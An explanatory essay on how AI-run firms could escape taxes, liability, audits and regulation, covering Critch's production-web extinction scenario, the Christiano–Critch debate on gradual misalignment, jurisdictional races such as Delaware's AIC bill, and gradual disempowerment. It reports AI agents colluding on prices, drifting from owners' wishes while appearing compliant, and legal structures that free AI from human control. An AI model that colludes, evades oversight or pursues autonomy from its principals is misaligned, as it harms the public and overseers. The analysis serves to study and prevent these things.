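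The tax has to fall on the harm itself. A flat tax of 10 on every unit of output would raise the cost of the clean process to 34 and the cost of the old one to 30, so firms would keep using the old one. Fullerton, Hong and Metcalf estimate that, where there is no existing tax, a tax on output achieves less than half the benefit of a tax on emissions. According to McGowan's summary of their article, Charles Goetz and James Buchanan similarly objected that a tax on output wouldn't make an industry whose firms harm each other efficient, because the firms would still choose the wrong methods of production. In the aquifer example, a tax on computing gives firms no reason to use less water for each computation.

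### How AI would change taxes and liability

Many of the harms that AI agents might do are harder to measure than smoke from a chimney. To tax misleading advertisements, a regulator would have to decide which ones were misleading and how much harm each did. AI could make some of this easier, because agents can record everything they do and other AI systems can search the records. But regulators would need access to those records and some assurance that they were complete.

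In the layoff model, a tax of $30 on each automated task would make each firm take its rivals' losses into account, so all seven would stop at 35%. A tax on profits wouldn't change their choice, because the most profitable level of automation before the tax is still the most profitable after it. A universal basic income would support living standards but wouldn't change the incentive to automate. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that tax authorities could estimate automation from payroll records and audits of what firms buy. They warn that a tax in one country could push automation abroad.

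Payroll records would not cover firms that never had staff. A start-up that uses AI agents from its first day can lay off no one and still take customers from firms that employ people. The authority would have to estimate how many people such a firm would have employed, which gets harder as fewer comparable firms with human staff remain. A tax on computing power would be easier to collect, but it would also fall on AI used to cure diseases or help workers do their jobs.

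Liability puts a price on harm by letting victims sue. Fullerton (2001) describes the economist Ronald Coase's argument that private bargaining can achieve the same result whoever holds the legal rights. For example, if neighbours can claim 10 for each unit a firm produces, the firm treats that 10 as a cost. If the firm has the right to pollute and neighbours offer it 10 for each unit it doesn't make, producing a unit means giving up 10, so its incentive is the same. But the neighbours receive money in the first case and pay it in the second. The human share therefore depends a lot on whether people or AI-run firms start with the right.

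Coase's argument also requires bargaining to be cheap, which it rarely is when thousands of firms each do a little harm to millions of people. AI agents could help by filing small claims that no human lawyer would take on, but they could equally help firms contest every claim.

An AI-run firm may have too little money to pay for the damage it causes. Suppose a firm owns assets worth 100 and has a 10% chance of causing damage worth 1,000. The expected harm is 100, but the firm can lose only what it owns, so its expected liability is 10. Human owners can also limit their liability by using companies with few assets, but they usually care about their reputations and can go to prison. An agent that can close one company and open another within minutes has less to lose. Governments could require such firms to carry insurance, as many already require drivers to do, or to leave a deposit before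 they trade. Insurers would have a reason to inspect the agents and charge more for dangerous ones.

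## Automated firms that trade mainly with each other

Taxes and lawsuits influence a firm only while auditors can follow what it does and courts can seize its money. Auditing and seizure would both become harder if AI-run firms bought most of what they need from each other. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) tells several stories in which a self-sufficient network of such firms, which he calls a production web, leads to human extinction without any single person, firm or AI system being the cause.

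### The production web, stage by stage

In the first story, competing technology companies sell managers software assistants that analyse a company's cash flow, workflows and internal messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can also direct staff and settle disputes without them. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces some chief executives.

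The most automated companies negotiate fastest and increasingly trade with one another. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities trade with a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything. Together, these firms can make everything they need. One of them then develops software that can do engineering work, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of the firms, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

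Few people object at first, because the firms sell them plenty of goods at very low prices. Low prices also make it hard to bring a legal case, since courts in competition cases mainly consider whether consumers are worse off. The firms find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a useful trail. Even the firms' own board members can't tell whether the firms are serving people or merely appeasing them.

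By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the firms for basic needs, and the firms' facilities are too well defended to shut down. The firms no longer need to keep people happy. They gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

The early stages of the story resemble what employers already do when they automate separately, but the later stages assume much more. A review posted below the story praises it but objects that Critch assumes firms always make the most efficient change, when large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may resist.

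### When audits stop being informative

A larger number of transactions wouldn't by itself stop auditors from finding harmful deals. If 1% of a firm's deals harm people, a random sample of 300 will include at least one harmful deal about 95% of the time, whether the firm makes a million deals or a billion. But the auditor needs complete records to sample from and must be able to recognise a harmful deal.

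In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect checking agents' work to become the main bottleneck in an economy run by AI agents. Cheaper computing keeps lowering the cost of doing a task, while the cost of checking the result depends on human time. The gap between these costs is widest for long projects whose effects take years to appear. A firm may gain by using agents that nobody has checked, because it keeps the savings while other people bear much of the risk.

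AI systems could check each other, but Catalini and colleagues warn that they may share blind spots. Human checkers may also become scarcer. People learn to judge work by doing it in junior jobs, and if firms automate those jobs, fewer people will gain the experience that senior auditors need. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* calls the possible result a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output soars while people lose control of what it is for.

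This argument is theoretical and applies better to some harms than to others. People can notice that a river is drying up without understanding every contract. The resources that run out in Critch's story are fairly easy to measure, so its last stage depends more on people being unable to act on what they find than on audits failing.

### A process that doesn't depend on who takes each step

Critch retells the story with different details to show how little they matter. In the second version, firms automate engineering before management. In the third, banks retain their role because some of them automate and keep up. Governments demand detailed reports from the firms, but those with looser rules attract business, so the stricter ones give way. All three versions end with the same network of firms and the same shortages.

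He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The group gets there even if different people lead at different times, and anyone who wanders off usually catches up. In the production web, competition similarly keeps automation going by rewarding whichever firm automates the next step.

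This is why stopping one firm may achieve little. In the earlier example of four competing manufacturers, total output was 64 units. If a court closed one of them, the other three would expand until total output was 60. Closing a quarter of the firms would therefore reduce output, and the harm that came with it, by only about 6%.

Aligning one firm can fail for the same reason. A firm whose AI pays for a cleaner process can lose its customers to cheaper rivals, as in the earlier pollution example. Critch therefore recommends reducing competitive pressure across an industry as well as making individual agents care about people. He notes that persuading the whole group to skip the restaurant can be easier than persuading one member to leave.

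The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander described an earlier version of the idea in 2016. His "ascended economy" is a self-contained network of companies that runs without people and gradually comes to disregard their values. Critch also claims that the order of events and the identity of the firms make little difference.

One of his versions fits uncoordinated displacement less neatly because it includes a small coalition, which the slower versions don't need. Over about two years, automated organisations trade in a digital currency, and three of them start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. These three form the coalition when they agree to divide the planet into three sectors to avoid a conflict.

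### Would an aligned firm act against its shareholders?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised the main objection in the comments on Critch's post. He argued that a firm that serves its shareholders can be just as automated as any other, join the same network, trade at the same speed and reinvest just as much. He asked at what point such a firm would use its resources against its shareholders' interests.

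Competition explains why firms produce and save a lot, but Christiano argued that it doesn't determine what happens to the proceeds. A firm that serves its shareholders can spend its profits on food if they need it, and if water is running out, the firm can warn the board and help negotiate a limit with other firms. He concluded that the AI systems in the story must be misaligned in the ordinary sense of not trying to do what their owners want. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, made a similar objection.

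Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. He imagines an automated chief executive that at first meets the board regularly to check that its decisions match what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to act with fewer of them. It may warn that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well, but the board accepts this in order to keep up with rivals. Every board would prefer all companies to keep the meetings, but they fail to reach an agreement. (Competition law may even discourage them from trying.)

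Small losses can accumulate. If each of 10,000 successive decisions preserved 99.99% of what the owners cared about, only about 37% would remain. This assumes that the losses compound and nobody corrects them. An AI chief executive that noticed the drift and reported it could stop the decline early.

Christiano was not persuaded. He thought a system that keeps its owners content with each decision while drifting away from what they really want is a standard example of misalignment. The dispute is therefore partly about what "aligned" means. Critch counts the chief executive as highly aligned because it follows the board's instructions, while Christiano counts it as misaligned because of what those instructions lead to.

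Christiano and Critch agree on more than this exchange suggests. Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* soon afterwards and described Critch's story as similar in many ways. In an interview with Filan (2021), he said he expected a failure to look like the world gradually going wrong. He compared humanity to someone who is rich on paper and gives instructions to subordinates, but never sees anything happen and can't work out whom to hold responsible. He also thought people would find it hard to stop delegating to AI, because nothing else would do the work as efficiently.

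### The cost of staying answerable to people

The rest of the dispute is about how much growth a firm gives up by consulting its owners and paying for what they need. Suppose two firms start with equal wealth. One grows by 10% a year, and the other grows more slowly because it keeps meeting its board. After 50 years, the slower firm still has 39% of their combined wealth if it grows by 9% a year, but only 9% if it grows by 5%.

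Christiano expects the loss to be very small. He estimated that someone who saves 95% of their income, in a world where the average is 99%, would lose about half of their share of wealth by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction of income saved, the loss is closer to a third.) In an economy that large, even a tiny share would easily support everyone now alive, provided they could still buy land, food and energy with it.

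Critch accepts that supporting people would take few resources in the long run. He worries about the early period, when firms that ignore human values may gain an advantage too small to alarm regulators but large enough to change who leads an industry. Human meetings could also become a greater disadvantage as AI gets faster. A two-day wait for the board is a much bigger setback for a firm that completes a deal in a minute than for one that negotiates for weeks.

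Carl Shulman, another researcher who joined the discussion, doubted that governments would let this continue. He argued that a few major powers produce a large share of the world's output and already regulate companies for much less serious reasons than extinction, and that honest AI advisers would warn them in time. Critch still estimated at least a 10% chance that humans would die out this century because competing cultures gave up control of their technology, compared with about 3% for a takeover by a single power. Both figures were personal judgements from 2021.

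Christiano's view would look stronger if companies kept their boards' right to inspect and overrule AI agents even when rivals gave it up, and lost no business as a result. Critch's would look stronger if companies dropped checks that they said they wanted to keep.

### Does an economy need human customers?

Korinek considers it a fallacy that automated firms need humans to buy what they make. In the framework described earlier, machines absorb resources just as people do, so an economy of only machines could both produce and use a large amount of output.

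Suppose an economy has 100 machines, each of which wears out after a year. A power company uses 40 of them to generate electricity. A factory uses that electricity and the other 60 machines to build 110 new machines. The next year, the economy is 10% larger, although no person has bought anything.

Both firms can also make a profit. If a machine costs $1, the power company spends $40 on machines and sells its electricity for $44. The factory spends $60 on machines and $44 on electricity, and sells the new machines for $110. Each firm earns 10% on its machines. The firms are each other's customers and can continue as long as they have enough land and raw materials.

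If people owned both firms in this example, they could take 10 machines' worth of income each year and the economy would stay the same size. If they took the value of one machine, the economy would still grow by 9%. A machine-only economy is therefore possible, but people receive something from it only if the firms pay their owners. Something must also keep the firms investing when no person wants the result, such as an agent whose goal is growth, or the kind of selection that Ely and Szentes describe.

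Today's economy is far from this. Household spending accounts for roughly two thirds of US output, and most of what firms sell to each other goes into products that people eventually buy. AI companies' revenue comes largely from human users and firms with human customers.

### When people and AI stop trading

Humans might also choose not to trade with AI firms. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models agents that decide how to divide their spending between their own products and each other's, while a fixed amount of money circulates among them. Each agent cares about its long-run satisfaction, once the circulation of money has settled into a steady pattern.

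Suppose a human community gets 1 unit of satisfaction from each dollar it spends on its own products and *b* units from each dollar it spends on AI products. The AI spends all its money on the community's products. If the community also buys only its own products, all the money ends up with the community, which gets 1 unit for each dollar in the economy. If it buys only AI products, each side holds half the money on average, so the community gets *b*/2 units. Buying from the AI is better only if *b* is greater than 2, so AI products that gave 80% more satisfaction per dollar would still leave the community worse off, with 0.9 units instead of 1.

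In general, if the AI spends a fraction *q* of its money on the community's products, the community gains by buying AI products only if

*q*(*b* − 1) > 1.

The less the AI buys from people, the better its products must be. If it spends half of its money on the community, *b* has to exceed 3. If it buys nothing (*q* = 0), no product is good enough, because none of the money that the community spends on AI products comes back. For this reason, the model with two agents always has an equilibrium without trade. With more agents, Cai and colleagues find equilibria in which much more powerful AIs contribute nothing to weaker agents, because the weaker agents don't buy from them.

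The requirement that AI products be at least twice as good is unrealistic. It arises because, in the model, a community with twice as much money gets twice as much satisfaction from its own products, even with no more workers or hours. In a real economy, the extra money would mostly raise prices. The side that was short of money would also have to cut its prices, which would attract buyers again. But the model illustrates a real constraint. If AI firms buy nothing from people, people can keep buying from them only with savings or income from shares, land or taxes.

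Each agent in the model can also represent a whole country. Its residents would have to act together to avoid AI products, because a single shopper who buys the cheaper product keeps all the savings, while the lost income is spread across everyone else. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that a community may lose jobs and growth if it hands all its work to cheap outside agents that add nothing to its wealth.

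If people and AI firms did stop trading, people could still grow food and make things for each other as they do now, as long as they could get land and energy. AI firms could outbid them for both, leaving them worse off than before AI. Restrepo acknowledges this problem for his zone without AI, but the model leaves it out because it contains neither land nor energy.

### Trials of AI-run businesses

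Experiments with AI-run businesses have been small. In spring 2025, the AI company Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs let the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by message, while people did the physical work. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800. The model sold metal cubes at a loss, gave away discounts, and for a time told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. Anthropic reported better results later that year with newer models and more tools.

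AI models have done better at running simulated businesses. Andon Labs gives models $500 to run a simulated vending-machine company for a year. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average. When it competed with other agents in a related test, it proposed that they all charge the same prices, which is a form of coalition. A simulation has no broken machines or real customers, though, so the profits are weak evidence of how the model would do in a real business.

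Trade between agents has mostly taken place in simulations too. In late 2025, Microsoft researchers simulated a marketplace with 100 agents acting for customers and 300 acting for businesses. The customers' agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, so a quick reply could matter much more than a good product. If real agents behaved this way, firms that waited for human approval would lose sales even when they offered better value, which is the kind of pressure Critch describes.

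Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, survey what economists know about such markets and find large gaps. Researchers have run few tests of how agents perform in groups, and small differences between agents and people could have large effects once many agents interact. Hadfield and Koh cite earlier work in which most language models did barely better than guessing on problems about maximising profit. Those models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

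Financial markets provide the closest real example, because automated traders already deal with each other much faster than people can follow. Hadfield and Koh note that trading algorithms probably worsened the "Flash Crash" of 2010, which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Prices began to recover after an exchange automatically paused trading in a key contract for five seconds. The exchange could stop all the algorithms at once, so nobody had to find or fix the one at fault. This supports Critch's advice to intervene in the whole system, but the pause worked because every trader depended on a platform that could halt trading.

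### The links that still need people

A production web would need to replace people at every stage that it can't do without, and several stages still depend on them.

- **Physical work.** People build and repair power stations, install servers and run most mines. Even the office shop needed someone to fill the shelves.
- **Responsibility.** Customers and insurers want someone who can answer for a mistake. Catalini and colleagues expect people to keep setting goals, checking results and accepting liability even after machines do most of the work in between.
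- **Final demand.** Most firms still depend, directly or through their customers, on what households buy.
- **Legal standing.** An AI agent generally can't own a company, sign a contract in its own name or defend itself in court.

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can collapse while some tasks still require people. But those tasks may give people a way to stop the web of automated firms. If only human electricians could connect new data centres to the grid, a law or a strike could halt expansion even if the electricians were badly paid. They would need to act together, since a firm could replace any one electrician who refused.

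These links could also disappear at different speeds. Replacing electricians requires many capable robots, which would take years to build, while a single vote could change the legal standing of AI agents. Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to hold agents accountable. Governments could require every agent to be registered to a person or company that answers for what it does, although courts are often reluctant to hold people liable for actions they couldn't foresee or control. Or governments could let agents sue and be sued in their own names, which would require the agents to hold assets that a court could seize. The second approach would make it easier to compensate victims, but it would also let agents own property, which a production web would need to operate without human owners.

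## Competition between governments to host AI-run companies

The law of the place where a company registers determines whether its AI agent can own property or be held liable for damage. Companies can choose where to register. A government that attracts them gains fees, taxes and investment, while some of the harm they do falls on people elsewhere. Governments may therefore relax their rules one after another, even if all of them would prefer strict ones. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes governments relaxing their rules in this way in one version of its "production web" scenario.

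### Why both countries relax their rules

Suppose ten AI-run firms can operate from either of two countries, A and B. Each firm brings its host 10 in taxes and other income. Under strict rules, the firms do no harm. Under loose rules, the firms have lower costs, but each causes 8 in harm, 4 to its host and 4 to the other country. The firms all go to the country with looser rules, or split evenly if the rules are the same.

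| | B keeps strict rules | B relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps strict rules** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets −40, B gets 60 |
| **A relaxes** | A gets 60, B gets −40 | A gets 10, B gets 10 |

If A relaxes alone, it gains 100 from hosting all ten firms and suffers 40 of the harm, which leaves it with 60 instead of 50. If B has already relaxed, A gets 10 by following and −40 by staying strict. Each country therefore relaxes, regardless of what the other does. Both end up with 10, and neither hosts more firms than it did at the start.

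The result depends on how much harm crosses the border. If all of it stayed in the host country, A would get only 20 if it alone relaxed its rules, so neither country would want to go first. But a country that had already lost its firms to a rival with looser rules would still gain 10 by copying it, so one reckless government could start a race that sensible governments would then join.

Whether A gains by relaxing its rules also depends on how easily firms move. If only three of B's five firms would leave for looser rules, A would host eight firms and get 48, less than the 50 it had before. At least four would have to move for A to gain.

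### Companies with no human members

*The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, 2016) argues that an AI system can already exercise many of a person's private legal rights through a limited liability company (LLC). An LLC's owners aren't personally liable for its debts, and they can write almost anything into its operating agreement, including a rule that the company will do whatever a certain program decides.

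In the simplest version of the technique, a person forms an LLC, puts such a rule in the agreement and then withdraws. The company still owns its property and can sign contracts, but it has no members and the program makes its decisions. However, many US states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern's alternative avoids this by using two LLCs with identical agreements. The founder makes each company a member of the other and then leaves both, so each company's only member is the other company.

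The lawyer Matthew Scherer argues that courts would not accept a company without members, though he agrees that an AI system could effectively control an LLC. According to Government Technology, Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, doubted that an AI agent could start an LLC, because of the "human touches" in the state's rules. This objection is weaker against Bayern's version, in which a person starts the company. But it would still be hard to avoid involving people later. For example, US banks generally have to identify someone who controls a company before they open an account for it.

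An AI agent may not need Bayern's loop of companies. A human owner who signs the forms and never interferes would give it nearly the same freedom, and the company would be legally ordinary.

Some states have gone further by passing laws for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which run on rules written into blockchain software and whose members usually vote with digital tokens. In 2021, Wyoming let DAOs register as LLCs. These companies still have members, but the law allowed an algorithm to manage one only if someone could update its software.

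### Why governments would compete for them

LoPucki (2018) argues in *Algorithmic Entities* that governments would compete to register companies controlled by AI. US states already compete for ordinary companies, which pay fees to the state where they register even if they do all their business elsewhere.

Many legal scholars think competition between governments to host companies does little harm to outsiders, because company law mostly governs relations between shareholders and managers, who all chose to take part. LoPucki replies that company law also determines who can control a company and what the public can find out about it. He expects a race "to no meaningful regulation at all" if companies want no regulation and can choose their regulator. He thinks AI-controlled companies would do best in crime, because they would be hard to catch and impossible to imprison.

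He also points out that most US states registered companies without asking who controlled them, so they could not tell which ones an AI controlled. A 2021 federal law required companies to report their owners, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted those formed in the US. The exemption supports his worry about anonymity, but it is weaker evidence for his explanation, because the federal government made it and does not compete with the states for registrations.

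### Delaware's draft law

Delaware, where 68% of Fortune 500 companies were incorporated in 2022, is considering a law that would test LoPucki's prediction. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill, would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), managed by an AI agent. The AIC could own property, sign contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Its only member, a person or another Delaware company, would have to pay the AIC's debts only if the member left the AIC short of capital or used it for fraud or a wilful violation of the law.

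The bill would allow AICs only in a 30-month trial, or "regulatory sandbox". A committee would choose the participants and could exempt them from state rules if the agency responsible agreed. Every participant would have to be able to shut its agent down and open its records to inspection. Courts would presume that the agent intended any consequence that a prudent person could have foreseen, so victims would not have to prove what the agent meant to do. The bill would also bar one AIC from being a member of another. That rule alone might not stop an AIC from owning an ordinary LLC that owned a second AIC, though the committee would have to admit each AIC.

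Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, defend the plan by arguing that AI-run business will otherwise "migrate offshore", beyond the reach of any court. John Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the plan's work with industry. The argument may well be right, but any government could use it to justify going first. The investor Mark Cuban made the commercial case, telling governors who want more revenue that "First to market makes a killing", according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*.

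Delaware stands to lose revenue when companies leave, and Texas and Nevada have recently persuaded several well-known ones to do so. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that company fees and taxes bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and that Patibanda-Sanchez has cited income from AICs as part of the reason for the plan.

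Delaware also has only about 0.3% of the US population. If AICs did $100 million of harm spread evenly across the country, about $300,000 of it would fall on Delaware residents, while the state would collect all the registration fees. The payoff table assumed that the host suffers half the harm, so Delaware's temptation is much stronger than in the table.

Still, the bill isn't a clear example of a race to the bottom. An ordinary Delaware LLC needs no minimum capital and doesn't have to log what its software does or warn customers that it is experimental. Someone who wanted an AI to run a business with as little oversight as possible might prefer an LLC. The AIC adds legal certainty and a liability shield for the owner when no human made the decision.

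Critics mostly object to the shield. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) quotes state representative Frank Burns, who thinks it will "encourage riskier models to be used". A high capital requirement could discourage this, but the Secretary of State would set the minimum, and she would have a reason not to set it too high because her department also collects the fees.

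WHYY's *Not putting brakes on* reports that Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, defended "some loose regulation" because nobody is sure where the technology is going. The legislature may consider the bill in January 2027. A committee of the US House of Representatives has demanded the state's documents on the plan. Burns fears that Congress could take over company law altogether. The legal scholar Mark Roe has long argued that this threat restrains Delaware more than competition from other states does.

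### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed "automated companies" that use AI and need no employees for their ordinary work. A spokesperson for his office told CNA (*Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans*) that the aim was to make Argentina an attractive place to set up such companies, though none had yet promised to invest. One investor in AI start-ups doubted that the law alone would make much difference, because companies care more about talent, computing power and energy.

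Accounts of the bill differ on how much human control it requires. Lawyers told CNA that each company would need a human administrator. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* cites computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires who found that the original text allowed AI agents to sit on company boards.

Domestic opposition has pushed the bill toward stricter rules. The country's main industrial federation asked the Senate to drop automated companies, as did more than thirty civil society groups, according to Infobae's *Organizaciones civiles le pidieron a Patricia Bullrich eliminar las sociedades automatizadas* (2026). In August 2026, the leader of the governing bloc in the Senate said the bloc would change the bill to require identifiable humans responsible for each company. A government that still needs its citizens'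 votes can't always offer foreign firms rules as loose as it would like.

### The record of earlier races

Scholars have argued about Delaware since 1974, when William Cary accused it of leading a "race for the bottom" that favoured managers over shareholders. Roberta Romano replied in 1993 that competition between states was the "genius of American corporate law", because investors pay less for shares in companies with bad rules. Robert Daines later found that companies incorporated in Delaware were worth more than similar companies elsewhere, but Guhan Subramanian found that the premium had disappeared by the late 1990s. Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar doubt that states compete much, since most make little effort to attract companies.

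Even if Romano is right, her argument gives little reason to worry less about AI-run companies. Investors can lower a badly governed company's share price by refusing to buy its shares, but its neighbours and the victims of its fraud can't put that pressure on it.

A European case is closer to the Delaware plan because it concerned minimum capital, which protects a company's creditors. In 1999, the European Court of Justice ruled that Denmark had to register a branch of a British company, even though the company's Danish owners had set it up in Britain to avoid Denmark's capital requirement. Thousands of German businesses then registered in Britain. In 2008, Germany introduced a type of company that needs €1 of capital instead of €25,000.

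The average corporate tax rate across countries fell from around 40% in 1980 to below 25% by 2020. But corporate tax revenue in rich countries held up as a share of the economy, partly because governments removed deductions and profits grew.

In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinational companies. If a company reports a profit of 100 in a country that taxes it at 5%, the agreement lets its home country collect the other 10 as a top-up. The low-tax country could then raise its own rate to 15% without making the company any worse off, so a rate below 15% no longer attracts much business. An agreement like this would move both countries in the payoff table back to 50. But the agreement is fragile. In January 2026, after the US had threatened to retaliate, the countries agreed to exempt groups with US parent companies from the main top-up rules.

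The best evidence against a general race to the bottom comes from research on pollution rules. Most studies find that strict rules have only a small effect on where factories locate, because complying usually costs much less than moving away from customers and skilled workers. But some dirty industries do move. After the US tightened its limit on lead in the air in 2009, battery recycling grew in Mexico, and the economists Shinsuke Tanaka, Kensuke Teshima and Eric Verhoogen found that low birth weight became more common near the Mexican plants.

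These cases differ mostly in how hard it is to move. A company can change where it registers or reports its profits by filing paperwork, but it can't move a steelworks that way. Moving an AI-run company would be closer to filing paperwork, since it could copy its software to another country in minutes and has no staff who would refuse to relocate. It would still need computers, which are expensive to move.

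### Tax breaks, delays and new limits on AI

Governments compete hard to attract new data centres. More than 30 US states offer them tax breaks, and Virginia's sales tax exemption cost the state about $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year. Estimates of how well these incentives work differ widely. The economist Timothy Bartik estimates that typical business incentives change the location decisions of 2% to 25% of the firms that receive them, so most of the money goes to firms that would have come anyway. Virginia's legislative auditor estimated in 2019 that 90% of the data centre investment that received the exemption would have gone elsewhere without it. Both estimates could be right. Data centres buy huge amounts of equipment and can serve customers from far away, so tax breaks may influence them more than most businesses.

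In 2026, the European Union postponed the duties that its AI Act places on high-risk systems. This could be a sign of competition with the US and China, since the European Commission presented the change as a way to make Europe more competitive. But the Commission also argued that the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready, which would have justified a delay even without foreign rivals.

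Other governments have become stricter. Texas paused data-centre connections in 2026, and Illinois passed an AI audit law. The payoff table helps explain the Texas pause, because an electricity shortage mostly hurts people on the same grid, and an existing data centre can't be moved.

US states have also kept legislating on AI despite President Trump's opposition to separate state policies. Delaware Public Media's *Delaware lawmakers mull state response to AI at national legislator conference* (2026) cites a count of 150 AI-related laws passed in 2025 and more than 1,500 bills under consideration in 2026. These totals don't show how strict the laws are, and some of the bills promote AI, but they suggest that fear of losing business hasn't stopped states from acting.

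### When governments copy stricter rules

Stricter rules can spread too, particularly when they apply to everyone who sells in a market. California's limits on car exhaust are the classic example. Carmakers complied because they didn't want to lose California's drivers, and other states adopted the same limits. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the EU's version the Brussels effect.

Suppose a company sells an AI agent in two countries, one with strict rules and one with loose rules. Selling the strict version in the loose country would lose it 3 units of profit, while maintaining a separate loose version would cost 5, so it sells the strict version in both. It may then ask the loose country to adopt the strict rules, since the company already follows them and they would also bind its local rivals. If the loose country's market were ten times larger, the loss would be 30 and the company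 would maintain two versions. AI may weaken this pressure toward strict rules by making it much cheaper to write and test a separate version for each country.

Delaware can be strict when its rules apply to whoever serves its residents. In 2026, Governor Meyer signed privacy laws that cover any company handling the data of at least 10,000 consumers, according to WGMD's *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents And Businesses*. The law firm Morrison Foerster lists another new Delaware law that bars AI agents from holding a licence as a nurse or physician. A company can't escape either law by registering in Nevada, so the state loses few registrations by passing them, whereas its company law has to compete with that of other states.

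Other governments could remove much of the advantage of registering under loose rules by refusing to deal with companies that do so. A commentary from the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2016) notes that a US LLC might operate in Germany, but that it is unclear how far countries will tolerate unfamiliar uses of foreign company forms. Germany could, for example, require any AI-run company that trades there to carry insurance and name a responsible person, wherever it is registered. Applying this to companies from other EU countries might require a change in EU law.

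Such a rule works because the company wants German customers. A company that traded only with other AI-run firms in countries with loose rules would lose nothing by staying out of Germany, and its pollution or fraud could still harm people there. Germany would then need a treaty with the host countries, or control over something the company couldn't get elsewhere, such as specialised equipment for making chips.

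## Political and cultural influence once institutions need fewer people

A government will use rules and treaties to protect people from AI-run companies only if it has a reason to care about those people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments have this reason largely because they need human work, and that AI could remove that need. They make the same argument about economies and cultures. They use "gradual disempowerment" to mean a slow loss of human influence over all three, which requires neither a sudden leap in AI's abilities nor AI systems that coordinate to seize power.

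### Explicit and implicit control

People exert explicit control over institutions when they deliberately steer them, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. They exert implicit control because institutions can't run without them. A king who never holds an election still needs farmers healthy enough to grow food and soldiers willing to fight.

Kulveit and colleagues think it is easy to underestimate implicit control because no society has ever been without it. They accept that states have seized property and committed genocide, and they don't claim that today's institutions are just. But even the worst regimes relied on people. This reliance left people some influence and eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic human needs.

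### The economy

People mostly produce things for other people. Households buy most of what the US economy produces, and about 60% of output goes to labour. A coffee farmer can supply office workers in Chicago without caring about them, because they have wages to spend.

Explicit control includes boycotts, strikes and decisions about where to work. A company that makes something most people consider harmful may have to pay more to attract staff, and its staff may leave or talk to journalists. If AI does the work, the company avoids both problems, and a strike by its few remaining employees does little damage.

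People lose their implicit control over the economy when their wages no longer pay for most of what it produces. Companies then serve whoever has the money, which could be AI-run firms or a small number of human owners. AI would also make more decisions about whom to hire, where to invest and which products to recommend.

Some of this could happen before AI is good enough to replace anyone. A student may decide against seven years of medical training if she expects AI to do the job by the time she qualifies, and hospitals may stop paying for training for the same reason. The resulting shortage of doctors would give hospitals another reason to buy AI.

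### The state

Citizens control a state explicitly through elections, courts and protests, and implicitly because it needs their taxes and their work as officials, police and soldiers. In 1986, for example, soldiers in the Philippines refused to attack crowds of protesters, and President Ferdinand Marcos fled the country.

A state that taxed AI companies instead of workers would have less reason to keep its citizens educated, healthy and content. If AI also ran its offices and security forces, a ruler would no longer need thousands of people to go along with an unpopular order. Elections could continue, but their results would matter only if whoever ran the state obeyed them.

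The behavior of AI-run security forces would depend on whose orders they follow. Developers could design them to refuse illegal orders, perhaps more reliably than frightened conscripts would. But a government would have to want such a system and leave it in place when it became inconvenient.

### Culture

People control culture explicitly when they choose what to publish, teach or condemn. They also control it implicitly, because culture depends on human minds to carry it. A belief that quickly ruined everyone who held it would struggle to survive, although many harmful customs have lasted for centuries.

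AI can now write stories, choose which ones people see, and keep people company. If AI systems also become a large part of the audience, ideas could spread among them whether or not those ideas are good for humans. Companies would also have a reason to design AI companions that keep people talking, even if this harms people's friendships. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises theories of gradual disempowerment but shares some of this concern. He cites an experiment in which children formed strong bonds with robots within days, although the robots couldn't speak.

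*Memetic Capture* (2026) calls culture the entry point for disempowerment, because people's values shape how they vote and what they want governments to regulate. It claims that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but the source it cites dates from 2014. Later evidence is mixed. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. This greatly changed what they saw but had no measurable effect on how polarised they were.

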